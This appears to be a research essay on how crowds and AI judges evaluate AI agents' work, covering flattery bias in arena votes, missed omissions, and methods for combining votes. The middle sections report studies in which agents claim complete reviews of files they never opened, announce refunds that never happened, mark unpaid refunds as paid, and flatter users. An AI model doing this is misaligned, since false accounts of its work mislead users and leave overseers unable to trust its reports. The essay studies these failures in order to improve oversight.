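Flattering answers were more likely to win, and wordier ones slightly less likely. Flattery had almost no correlation with achieving the user's goal, so flattering answers didn't win just because they were better at achieving it. Answers with better-calibrated confidence, which hedged where they should, were slightly less likely to win (odds ratio 0.91). This agrees with Hosking and colleagues' finding about assertive answers.

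The pooled flattery effect (1.33) is higher than the adjusted one (1.12), which suggests that the models that won more also tended to flatter more. Prolific instead attributes about 60% of the pooled effect to weak models that happen to flatter. The 60% is right, since the logarithm of 1.12 is about 40% of the logarithm of 1.33. But if the flattering models were mostly weak, they would lose more often, and the pooled figure would be lower than the adjusted one. Under either explanation, the adjusted figure is the better estimate of how much flattery helps an answer.

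Majority voting magnifies any leaning that voters share, even one of three percentage points. If two answers were equally good, a majority of 1,001 independent voters with that leaning would choose the more flattering one about 96% of the time. On Arena, a model that was consistently one standard deviation more flattering than its rivals would gain about 20 Elo points.

The main weakness of the 2.49 figure is that a language model decided which answers were effective, and no expert checked its decisions. It judged from the conversation whether an answer had achieved the user's goal, and a confident answer with a false claim can look successful to a language model as well as to a voter. The ratio shows that voters mostly agreed with the model about which answers were effective, which doesn't establish that they could tell true answers from false ones. Prolific itself describes the scores for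 surface features as proxies.

The ratio also leaves out most contests. In mid-2025, surface polish decided 6.6% of contests, and the share of taste wins was about 10 percentage points higher than the share of cheap wins, according to the report. If the 6.6% is the share of cheap wins, taste wins made up about 17% of contests, and roughly three quarters were neither.

Prolific sells access to human raters, so it has an interest in showing that they have good judgment. But it also published results that don't help its case, including that voters rewarded flattery. For example, the AI judge rated models that reason before answering highest for helpfulness and completeness, but voters ranked them in the bottom half. Hosking and colleagues also recruited their crowd through Prolific, so differences in worker quality probably don't explain the contrast between the two studies. The studies asked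 different questions, and people can be good at recognising a useful answer while missing the false statements in it.

The results on length are harder to reconcile, because longer answers did better in both of the Arena analyses. Different measures may explain part of the difference, since style control counts tokens, while the HUMAINE score seems to capture wordiness, which would separate padding from useful detail. Extra length also seems to help less as answers grow. On Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation of extra length went with 45% higher odds of winning among shorter answers but only 6% among longer ones. Hosking and colleagues found that workers preferred longer answers until the text began to repeat itself. Today's models already write at length, so adding more may no longer help them much.

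### Why polish decides more contests as models converge

Surface features can become more important when answers are closer in substance, even if voters don't change. Suppose the worse of two answers has an advantage in polish worth 0.25 in the Bradley-Terry formula, about the same as one standard deviation of length in 2024. If the better answer leads by 2 on substance, the polish lowers its chance of winning from 88% to 85%. If it leads by only 0.2, its chance falls from 55% to 49%, so the worse answer is more likely to win.

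Prolific reports that the share of contests decided on surface rose from 6.6% towards 9% between mid-2025 and 2026, while the gap between taste wins and cheap wins narrowed from about 10 percentage points to about 6. Newer models were no more flattering than older ones. Prolific attributes the change to more models being close in substance, which produces more near ties that a surface feature can settle.

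Polish alone doesn't seem to decide most close contests. Prolific tried to predict votes from everything it could measure about the conversations, including length, structure, hedging and flattery, and never got much above 66% accuracy. If these features decided most close contests, the predictions should have been more accurate. Prolific suspects voters were responding to things it couldn't measure well, such as whether an answer suited the person's situation.

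Voters do themselves no harm by choosing the more polished of two equally good answers. But two answers also seem nearly equal to voters who can't see the difference in substance. If one purifier report recommends a safe device and another recommends the device that gives off ozone, the parents may find them equally convincing, and the one with the better layout could win.

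## Whether people notice unfinished or failed work

Length and tone affect how raters judge what an agent has written, but the worst fault in a piece of work may be an omission. A parent who suspects that the purifier report gives the wrong running cost for a device can look the figure up. But if the report has no section on emissions, no sentence in it looks wrong, and a parent will notice the gap only after thinking that a report on purifiers should cover them.

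### Errors on the page and gaps in it

A rater can check a visible error against the facts, but needs a list of what the work should contain to notice an omission. A specific request supplies that list. If the association had asked for the price, noise level and emissions of five devices, any parent could have ticked off fifteen entries. Instead, it asked for "a clear recommendation", which an agent can write without mentioning emissions. The parents would have to make the list themselves, and reading the report first makes that harder. Szymanski and colleagues found that people who had already seen an AI's answer wrote criteria about that answer's features.

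The clearest measurements of this difference come from language models acting as judges. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested models that check medical notes drafted by AI from a recorded consultation. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in three published audits of such notes. Fox and colleagues took notes that matched the transcript and made damaged copies, removing a fact from some and adding or altering one in others. Eight versions of an AI judge then read the transcript and scored the notes.

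The test was whether a judge scored the damaged note below the intact one, with 0.5 meaning chance. The judges reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the damaged note had an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. Voting across several verdicts changed how readily the judges flagged notes, but didn't make them usefully better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones.

It helped to have the judge first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, which turns one open question ("is anything missing?") into many closed ones. Even so, the better of two such methods caught only 37% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones.

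Other tests also found that language models have trouble noticing omissions. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models were poor at finding text missing from a document, but did much better when a placeholder marked each gap. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) had a model review lists of acceptable answers. On lists with a clear right answer, the model beat chance by 28 percentage points at catching wrong entries, but by only 4 points at recovering missing ones.

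People may not share this weakness to the same degree. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed notes with planted errors and caught omissions about as often as other objective errors. But physicians know what a medical note should contain, while nineteen of the twenty parents may have no idea what belongs in a purifier report. I expect the gap between visible errors and omissions to be larger for lay raters than for physicians, although the physician study can't confirm this.

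### How often agents present unfinished work as finished

Raters would need to notice less if agents reliably said what they had left undone. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using jobs much like the purifier research. An agent had to review a large collection of files, such as the code of a billing service or 240 mathematical proofs, and write a one-page brief on its findings. It also had to explain how it had scoped the review. Every collection was small enough for the model to read in full.

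The researchers used the record of each agent's actions to see which files it had opened, and counted a file as opened if the model had been shown even one line unique to that file. By this generous standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. A separate AI judge compared each final report with the record. The researchers had also planted defects in the files so they could count how many the agents missed.

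| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Of the runs with unread files, 80.4% ended in a misleading report, which either made a false claim or didn't mention the gap. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The absence of a warning is therefore weak evidence that the agent opened every file. If none of the complete runs reported a gap, 988 reports contained no warning, and only 366 of them (37%) came from an agent that had done so.

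The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where defects were hardest to find. A rater who marks down a report for admitting a gap may therefore judge the quality of the work correctly, but also penalises the only incomplete reports that were honest about being incomplete.

The agent did not always find what was wrong with a file it had opened. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof, it sometimes certified the proof and restated the faulty step in corrected form, without mentioning the change. Someone who read only the report would see a valid argument. In the same reports, the model stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none.

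Smyth and colleagues also ran 1,200 tests in which they either required or forbade the agent to hand parts of the job to helper agents. With helpers, the average share of files opened rose from 87% to 97%. Far fewer runs were incomplete, so misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%. But among the runs that still left files unread, the share with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%. More thorough agents would therefore spare users many false reports, but they would be even less likely to warn users when a review was incomplete.

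These rates come from only five scenarios, which the researchers made demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore don't show how often it happens with ordinary requests.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted false successes on two existing benchmarks. One was AppWorld, where agents do errands in simulated email, shopping and payment apps and then record "success" or "fail" in a database. The apps are then tested to check whether the agent did the errand. When agents failed an errand and had recorded a result, that result was "success" 75.8% of the time. This figure covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two always recorded "success" when they finished. The underlying models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also now old.

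The second benchmark, tau2-bench, used newer models in simulated customer service. False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks. In a typical case, an agent told the customer that a refund was complete when the database had no record of one. In telecom tasks, where simulated customers could check the system's state themselves, false successes made up only 3% of failures. Customers are harder to mislead when they can see that the phone still doesn't work, but Advani warns that the telecom tasks may have differed in other ways too.

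Both percentages are shares of failures. On tau2-bench, the agents completed 8,146 tasks and falsely claimed success on another 616. If they also announced every real success, about 7% of their claims of success were false. Customers who checked every claim would find nothing wrong most of the time, so they would have little reason to keep checking.

### Why confident closing statements misled the judges

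Advani also tested whether AI judges could recognise false successes on tau2-bench. Five language models read complete conversations, including the agent's actions, and estimated whether the agent had finished the task. The score was the chance that a judge would rate a false success as more suspect than a real one, so 0.5 is again no better than guessing. The best judge scored 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help, nor did telling them to verify five criteria first.

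An accurate judge should treat an agent that falsely announces a refund the same as one that writes "I'm unable to apply that override," because both have failed. But when a judge rated one conversation of each kind, the false success was rated the worse failure only 18% to 30% of the time. Three of the judges also rated conversations with confident completion language as much more complete, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of the real outcome.

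This mistake is understandable, because agents that succeed usually say so at the end. But a failing agent can easily write a confident closing statement, just as it can easily produce a long list of links. The judges could have looked for the refund among the agent's actions, but apparently gave more weight to its summary of them. Hosking and colleagues found a similar mistake among human raters, who reported fewer errors in assertive answers.

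The closing statement is at most part of the explanation, however. When Advani removed it, the best judge improved only from 0.58 to 0.64, and another judge got slightly worse. The rest of the conversation probably contains confident language too.

On AppWorld, the agents wrote no closing statement, and the judges saw only a list of actions. Advani reports that the judges treated longer, more complex lists as a sign of completion and scored 0.54 at best. That score is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems, because the test compared false successes only with honest failures, so a judge that correctly recognised all of them as failures would also have scored about 0.5.

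### Thirty-six programmers and a silent defect

In an experiment with real faults to find, people did somewhat better than these judges but were just as easily reassured. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers supervised an AI coding agent. Most were intermediate Python users, while six were beginners and seven were advanced. Each completed six short tasks, such as adding up what a member owes after charges and refunds. The agent wrote the code, and the programmer could read it, edit it, test it or question the agent before handing it over.

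The code also had to pass a set of automatic checks. The researchers told participants that these covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement. Each programmer had two tasks in each of three conditions:

- In the first, the code was correct and passed the checks.
- In the second, it had a silent defect, which broke one of the less obvious requirements but still passed the checks.
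- In the third, it had a blatant defect, which failed the checks and came with a comment that explained the problem.

Programmers readily spotted the blatant defects but found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent ones (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was nearly as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed it, so asking them how sure they were would have revealed little. The time they spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it.

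Hardly anyone relied on the automatic checks alone. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in the 71 cases:

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| The programmer had a task with a silent defect | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

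Programmers fixed two more defects without going through these stages. The largest drop was between the second and third rows, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its own code. Such checks seem thorough but can't expose a fault that nobody has thought of. In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds. The supplied example wouldn't necessarily show this, but a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Five programmers produced a result that exposed a defect but didn't realise what it meant.

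Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience using AI agents made no measurable difference, so people who often delegate work to agents don't necessarily get better at checking it.

Feedback seemed to help. After three tasks, the programmers saw which of their solutions had worked, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They didn't check more often, but their checks were better targeted. The football bettors' bias, by contrast, grew over a season of losses. However, the programmers had just learned that code could pass every check and still be wrong, and one said this made them suspect a trap. Raters of open-ended work seldom get such clear feedback.

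Any extra alertness may also fade quickly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive.

### What a majority of fifteen would have caught

The experiment shows how detection varies from one defect to another, which is what matters for a vote, although the programmers weren't lay people, their tasks were well defined, and nobody combined their verdicts. The last column gives the chance that at least eight of 15 such raters, judging independently, would reject each piece of code. It assumes that each programmer who fixed a defect would have voted to reject the code and that everyone else would have approved it.

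| Task | Silent defect | Fixed by | Average confidence, out of 5 | Majority of 15 rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 | 98% |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 | 50% |
| Waiting list | Can keep a member's later request instead of the earlier one | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 | 36% |
| Equipment | Can keep an outdated reading | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 | 9% |
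| Attendance | Drops a member from a second class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 | 2% |
| Class times | Merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 | 0.001% |

The majority would almost always catch the billing defect and almost never catch the one in the class times. By Condorcet's theorem, a majority vote is more accurate than a single person when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and less accurate when each is more likely to be wrong. Averaged over the six tasks, a single programmer catches 40% of the defects and a majority vote of 15 catches 32%. In 73% of groups of 15, at least one person would have caught the class-times defect, but they would nearly always be outvoted.

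The individual rates are rough because there were only about a dozen people per task. One success in 12 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 38%, but even at that rate, a majority vote of 15 people would catch the defect less than a fifth of the time. Counting only repaired defects also slightly understates how many people would have voted against the code, because four programmers recognised a defect but failed to fix it. Including them would not make the vote reliable on the hardest tasks.

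Lay raters would probably do worse than the beginners at reading the code, but they might do better at noticing some of the consequences. For example, a member who had just received a refund would see the wrong total on the next bill without knowing any Python.

### What shows in the output, in use and in the record

The chance of noticing a failure therefore depends on where it leaves a trace. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) catalogue failures that can be sorted this way. They collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, found 4,367 that described an agent handling a job in a way its user hadn't expected, and identified 23 kinds of failure, several of which are forms of partial completion.

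Mittal and colleagues grouped the failures by what the agent did wrong. The table regroups some of them by when a lay person could first reasonably notice them, based on the study's definitions and examples.

| Where the failure shows | Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In the output | Idle execution | An agent works for half an hour on adding four languages to an app and changes nothing |
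| In the output, if the request named the missing part | Planning failure | The agent's plan leaves out one of the user's goals |
| In use | Premature termination | An agent announces that it has turned a website into a mobile app, but some screens don't work |
| In use | Execution misrepresentation, about a result | An agent reports writing a document, and the file is empty |
| In use | Self-evaluation bias | An agent reviews its own code and praises it, although a required feature is missing |
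| In the record of actions | Execution misrepresentation, about the process | An agent claims to have read a source that it never opened |
| In the record of actions | Execution deviation | An agent skips the tests that its own plan included |
| In the record of actions | Deceptive optimisation | An agent asked to find and fix a bug copies the known fix from the project's history |

Whether people notice failed work depends on the task and on who is looking. Mittal and colleagues describe an agent that processed refunds. When the payment system began rejecting its requests, the agent started marking refunds as paid in the database without sending any money. Its employer found out in an audit, but the customers could have noticed from their bank accounts. A rater who sees the finished work but isn't affected by its results lacks this source of information.

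The parents judged the purifier report from the output alone, so they could notice a missing price but not an unopened link. Using the recommended purifier might not reveal the ozone either, unless somebody measured the air. With the record, parents could see the unopened links without any training. Whether raters notice some failures therefore depends on what they are shown, even when it seems to depend on their expertise.

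In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) likewise argue that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. They add that giving overseers the full record is a poor solution because it is long and dense, the agent produces it faster than anybody can read it, and busy overseers take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent did whatever its plan described. A short list of the pages the agent opened would be far more useful to a lay rater than the whole log, so the design of checking tools matters. Even a perfect list has limits, since the agents in the study by Smyth and colleagues opened every file and still missed a third of the planted defects.

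Users expect more serious failures to be harder to notice. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users of AI agents to rate some of the 23 kinds of failure for seriousness and ease of noticing. Across the 23 kinds, seriousness and ease of noticing had a correlation of −0.61. Unfamiliarity may explain part of this, because people who had never encountered a kind of failure rated it as both more serious and harder to notice than people who had. Premature termination, the plainest form of unfinished work, received one of the lower seriousness ratings.

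Complaints and surveys also miss failures that people don't notice. Only 4 of 17 participants said they had experienced deceptive optimisation, compared with 13 of 16 for excessive flattery and apology. Flattery is easier to notice because it appears on the screen, so these numbers can't show which of the two is more common.

The same survey suggests that people, like Fox's judges, benefit from a list. Before seeing any descriptions, participants described a time when an agent had let them down. Only half gave a specific example of a delegation failure, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 kinds. When participants later read descriptions, at least one person reported having experienced each kind. The comparison is a little unfair, because the first question asked for one experience and the later ones covered five kinds of failure each. Still, none of the 73 participants mentioned flattery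 at first, though most of those later asked about it recognised it.

Planting defects in work can show which ones a particular crowd notices, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend this for testing reviewers of agents' work. To test whether a crowd notices unfinished work, the defects should include false claims about what the agent did, as well as deleted sections and wrong figures. A crowd that catches a wrong price may still approve a report with no section on emissions.

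## Ways of combining votes that can beat a majority

A crowd can vote to approve a defective piece of work even when some of its members know about the defect, as most groups of 15 programmers would have done with the defect in the class times. Other ways of combining votes give an informed minority more influence, but it is difficult to do this without giving the same influence to people who are mistaken.

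### Lowering the number of alarms needed

A developer can reject work when far fewer than half of the raters object to it. The raters answer the same question as before ("sound or defective?"), and the developer compares the number of objections, or alarms, with a threshold. Suppose that each rater catches a defect 39% of the time, as the programmers did with silent defects, and wrongly objects to sound work 10% of the time. With 15 independent raters, the choice of threshold makes a big difference:

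| Alarms needed to reject | Defective work rejected | Sound work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 79% |
| 2 | 99% | 45% |
| 3 | 97% | 18% |
| 4 | 90% | 6% |
| 5 | 76% | 1% |
| 8 (a majority) | 19% | 0.003% |

Defective work gets about six alarms on average, and sound work gets one or two. A majority vote rejects work only if it gets at least eight alarms, so it approves most work of both kinds.

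*Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) gives a general rule for setting such thresholds, or quorums. In a large group, the share of raters who object will be close to 39% for defective work and 10% for sound work, so any threshold between the two will separate defective from sound work almost perfectly. A majority vote does this only if raters object to defective work more than half the time and to sound work less than half the time.

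Under this rule, a group surprisingly needs a lower threshold when false alarms are very harmful. Sensible individuals then object only when they are very sure, so few object even to defective work, and the group will overlook such work if its threshold is too high. In one simulation by Marshall and colleagues, a false alarm counted as ten times as bad as a miss, and large groups did best with a threshold of 3.5% of their members.

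The parents' vote of sixteen to four for the purifier report is weak evidence either way, although it looks like a clear approval. If 39% of parents object to a defective report and 10% object to a sound one, four objections out of twenty are only about twice as likely for a sound report as for a defective one. Five objections would be about 2.6 times as likely for a defective report.

Correlated errors make a threshold of four less useful. If the 15 raters always voted alike, they would catch 39% of defects and reject 10% of sound work at any threshold. The programmers' results fall between that extreme and full independence, because some defects were much harder to notice than others. At the programmers' detection rates for the six silent defects, a threshold of four alarms would catch these defects 72% of the time on average, instead of 90%. That is still much better than the majority's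 32%, but it would catch the defect in the class times only 3% of the time.

False alarms can cluster in the same way. Suppose that one in ten sound reports looks suspicious, and that 55% of raters object to those but only 5% object to the rest. The average objection rate is still 10%, but a threshold of four rejects about 10% of sound reports instead of 6%. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that errors may correlate, but suggest that individuals who observe the same thing can often count as independent because their senses are noisy. That argument applies better to animals listening for a predator than to parents reading the same polished report.

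To choose a threshold, a developer needs to know both rates, which usually requires testing the crowd on a mix of sound work and work with planted defects. The rates apply only to defects like those in the test. On a fuzzy task, people also object for very different reasons, and four complaints about the layout count as much as four about the ozone. It is therefore safer to use the threshold to choose which reports an expert should check. If 10 of 100 reports are defective and raters judge independently, the expert would receive about 14 reports, 9 of them defective.

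### Weighting raters by estimated reliability

A threshold counts every alarm equally, although some raters are much better than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the right answers. They were thinking of patient records, in which doctors' observations of the same patient may differ.

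The method needs several votes on each item and many votes from each rater. In the usual version, a computer then does the following:

1. It takes the majority vote as a provisional verdict on each item.
2. It compares each rater's votes with the provisional verdicts to estimate how often that rater objects to defective items and to sound ones.
3. It uses those rates, and the estimated share of defective items, to calculate the probability that each item is defective.
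4. It re-estimates the raters' rates from these probabilities, then repeats steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example of step 3 that is easy to restate in terms of defects. Suppose that 20% of items are defective and that three raters object at these rates:

| Rater | Objects to defective items | Objects to sound items | Vote on this item |
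|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Defective |
| B | 65% | 30% | Defective |
| C | 90% | 20% | Sound |

The majority considers the item defective. To check this, we multiply the share of defective items by the chance that each rater would vote this way on one, and do the same for sound items:

Defective: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

Sound: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability that the item is defective is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%. Rater C rarely misses a defect, so C's approval outweighs objections from two people who often object to sound work. Even if half of all items were defective, the probability would be only 34%.

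The method handles careless raters particularly well. A rater who approves 90% of items regardless of quality approves sound and defective work at the same rate, so their votes cancel out of the calculation. Consistently harsh or lenient raters can still be useful, because the calculation adjusts for their habits. Passonneau and Carpenter used the method to label the meanings of 45 words in context, with up to 25 crowd workers per example, at less than half the cost of the conventional approach with trained annotators.

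But the method infers skill from agreement, so a shared bias looks like skill. For example, if the twenty parents judge 100 reports, sixteen might always go by the number of links, while four open the links and always reach the right verdict. The two groups agree on 60 reports and reach opposite verdicts on 40. The provisional verdicts match those of the sixteen every time, so the computer rates the sixteen as always right and the four as right only 60% of the time. In fact, the four are always right, and the sixteen are right only 60% of the time. Repeating the steps doesn't help, because the new weights produce the same verdicts.

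Passonneau and Carpenter describe a real case of shared error, in which annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-identify names in a text and so agreed more often while being wrong. A developer can reduce the problem by including items with known answers, such as reports with planted defects, and judging raters partly on those. The weights then depend less on how often a rater agrees with the others. However, a parent who is good at spotting wrong prices may still know nothing about ozone.

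Fuzzy tasks pose another problem for the model, which assumes that each item has a true category. If most raters care about readability and a few care about evidence, it will treat the second group's priorities as errors. It also can't learn much from one vote per item, which is all an ordinary Arena contest provides.

### Weighting votes by confidence

Raters can also report how sure they are. The developer can then choose the verdict with the highest total confidence, the one with the highest average confidence, or the one given by the most confident rater. These rules all assume that people tend to be more confident when they are right.

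In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) had people answer questions alone. He then paired them for analysis and took the more confident person's answer to each question. In one task, 38 people judged which of two brief displays contained an odd item and rated their confidence. Other tests used pairs of lines or shapes, some chosen because most people would misjudge them.

| Task | Better member of the pair | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
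|---|---|---|---|
| Odd item | 67.8% correct | 69.9% | 64.9% |
| Longer line, where most people are right | 81.6% | 85.0% | 77.1% |
| Longer line, where most people are wrong | 25.0% | 17.1% | 34.2% |
| Larger shape, where most people are right | 83.3% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Larger shape, where most people are wrong | 28.1% | 22.5% | 29.7% |

Following the more confident person improved accuracy when most people were right and reduced it when most were wrong. Koriat's explanation is that people form an opinion by sampling what they know or notice about a question, and feel confident when it all supports the same answer. Since different people sample much the same information, confidence indicates how many others would agree, whether or not they are right. For example, if two people disagree about whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra, the more confident one is more likely to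 be wrong.

This is a serious problem for work that is polished but defective. The purifier report's links, layout and tone suggest careful research, so the parents who rely on them will probably feel sure. Confidence wouldn't have helped much with the programmers either, because those who missed a silent defect were nearly as confident as those who fixed one.

Some evidence from judgments of quality is more encouraging. In *Extracting the Wisdom from the Crowd*, Görzen and Laux (2019) asked paid online workers to answer general knowledge questions and evaluate ideas for a perfume business. A rule based on average confidence identified high-quality ideas better than majority voting did. But Görzen (2019), in *Essays on Crowd-based Idea Evaluation*, found that more experienced workers were more confident even when their ratings differed from the experts'. Confidence may therefore help identify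 promising ideas without being a safe way to choose which workers to believe.

If developers could recognise misleading questions in advance, they could follow the confident raters on ordinary questions and the hesitant ones on misleading questions. Commenting on Koriat's results in The Psychologist, Ralph Hertwig of the University of Basel asked whether any cues would help identify the misleading questions. One answer came five years later, from a method in which people say what they expect others to think.

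### Surprisingly popular answers

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give that answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if it isn't the most popular.

Their main example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people say yes, because they know that Philadelphia is a large historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that 60% of people say yes, and that 90% would if Philadelphia really were the capital. People know both of these figures but not which situation they are in, and before thinking of any evidence they consider the two equally likely. The calculation then goes as follows:

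- Someone who says yes gives Philadelphia a 60% chance of being the capital (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)) and so predicts 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% yes votes.
- Someone who says no gives it a 20% chance (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4)) and so predicts 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%.
- The average prediction is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66% = 73%.

The actual yes vote is only 60%, so "no" is more popular than people predicted, and it wins. If Philadelphia were the capital, the average prediction would be 77% and the actual vote 90%, so "yes" would win.

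Real people don't do this arithmetic, but their answers followed the same pattern. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. Prelec told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention."

The predictions contain information that confidence ratings don't. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions on which two thirds of people say yes with 67% confidence and one third say no with 83% confidence. The right answer is no to one question and yes to the other. Any rule that uses only votes and confidence must give the same answer to both, so it gets one wrong even if everybody reasons perfectly.

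Across 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for questions about state capitals but 14% for general knowledge questions answered by Mechanical Turk workers. On the 290 questions where people also gave their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than confidence-weighted voting and 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident, though the second difference could be due to chance.

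The study of art prices comes closest to judging open-ended work. Twenty art professionals and 20 graduate students with no art training estimated the prices of 90 modern artworks. Both groups knew that expensive works are rare, so they usually guessed low. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority vote of the professionals reached that verdict only 10% of the time. The new method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a "high" verdict from 50% to about 25%. It therefore works much like an alarm threshold, except that the raters' predictions set the threshold for each item.

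Suppose the sixteen parents who approved the purifier report predicted 90% approval on average, and the four who objected predicted 75%. The average prediction would be 87%, well above the actual 80%, so the method would reject the report. But if only one parent knew about the ozone, actual approval would be 95%. If the other nineteen predicted 95% and that parent predicted 90%, the average would be 94.75%, and the method would narrowly approve the report. The informed minority has to be large enough to stand out from small errors in people's predictions, and its members have to know they are in the minority.

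Lay raters may not be able to usefully predict how others will vote on an unfamiliar kind of work. The economist Aurélien Baillon pointed out that if they all guess an even split, the method gives the same result as a majority vote. Near-even predictions may have limited the improvement among the Mechanical Turk workers, whose average predictions were between 40% and 60% on 81% of questions. Consistently optimistic predictions would be worse. If 90% of parents approve of a typical sound report but expect 95% to do so, the method will reject it.

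Later studies have extended the method but haven't directly tested it on the quality of open-ended work. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, by Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues, adapted it to rank several options. In tests on football, basketball and US elections, the method gave the most accurate predictions only when the people making them knew the subject. All these questions have right answers. If the quality of a report is only a matter of taste, the report isn't bad just because more people dislike it than expected.

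### Voting on each requirement

So far the raters have given a single verdict on each piece of work. They could instead vote separately on each thing it needs to do, but this can reverse the result. Suppose that the purifier report must cover running costs, cite sources that support its claims, and recommend a safe device. The twenty parents judge it as follows:

| Parents | Costs covered? | Sources support claims? | Device safe? | All three? |
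|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Result | 16 to 4 for yes | 16 to 4 for yes | 16 to 4 for yes | 12 to 8 for no |

Each requirement passes with 80% of the vote, yet only 40% of the parents think the report meets all three. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox, because the same conflict can arise when judges vote on the separate elements of a case. No parent has contradicted themselves, but the report passes if the association asks about each requirement separately and fails if it asks whether the report meets all three.

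Voting by requirement works better if the objections are mostly random mistakes. Suppose each of 15 parents judges each requirement correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others. If a report meets all three requirements, a parent will recognise this only 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so a majority vote on the whole report will approve it about 10% of the time. A majority is right about any one requirement 95% of the time, so separate votes will approve the report 86% of the time. If a report fails one requirement, separate votes will wrongly approve it less than 5% of the time.

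The reverse is true if the objections come from knowledge that other parents lack. Four parents may have noticed a missing cost, another four may have opened a link, and the last four may know about ozone. All twelve would be right to object, but if the requirements were voted on separately, each group would lose by sixteen to four. If the parents instead vote on the single question "does the report meet all three requirements?", the twelve can combine their objections without agreeing on what is wrong.

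A developer could ask raters about each requirement separately and look more closely at any report where at least four object to the same requirement. But each added requirement is another chance of a false alarm. If 15 independent raters each wrongly object 10% of the time, a threshold of four flags 6% of sound reports with one requirement, 16% with three and 44% with ten. With ten requirements, raising the threshold to five lowers the false alarm rate to 12% but misses more defects.

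Voting on each item separately also assumes that the list is complete and that good work must meet every item on it. Both assumptions often fail on fuzzy tasks. An excellent report can have one weak section, and if nobody put emissions on the list, sixteen approvals of everything else won't show that emissions are missing.

### Ruling out wrong answers

Sometimes nobody in the crowd can identify the right answer, but different people can each rule out particular wrong ones. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) presents a way to measure an AI system's accuracy from this partial knowledge. Its example is a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient but can say that the problem isn't heart disease.

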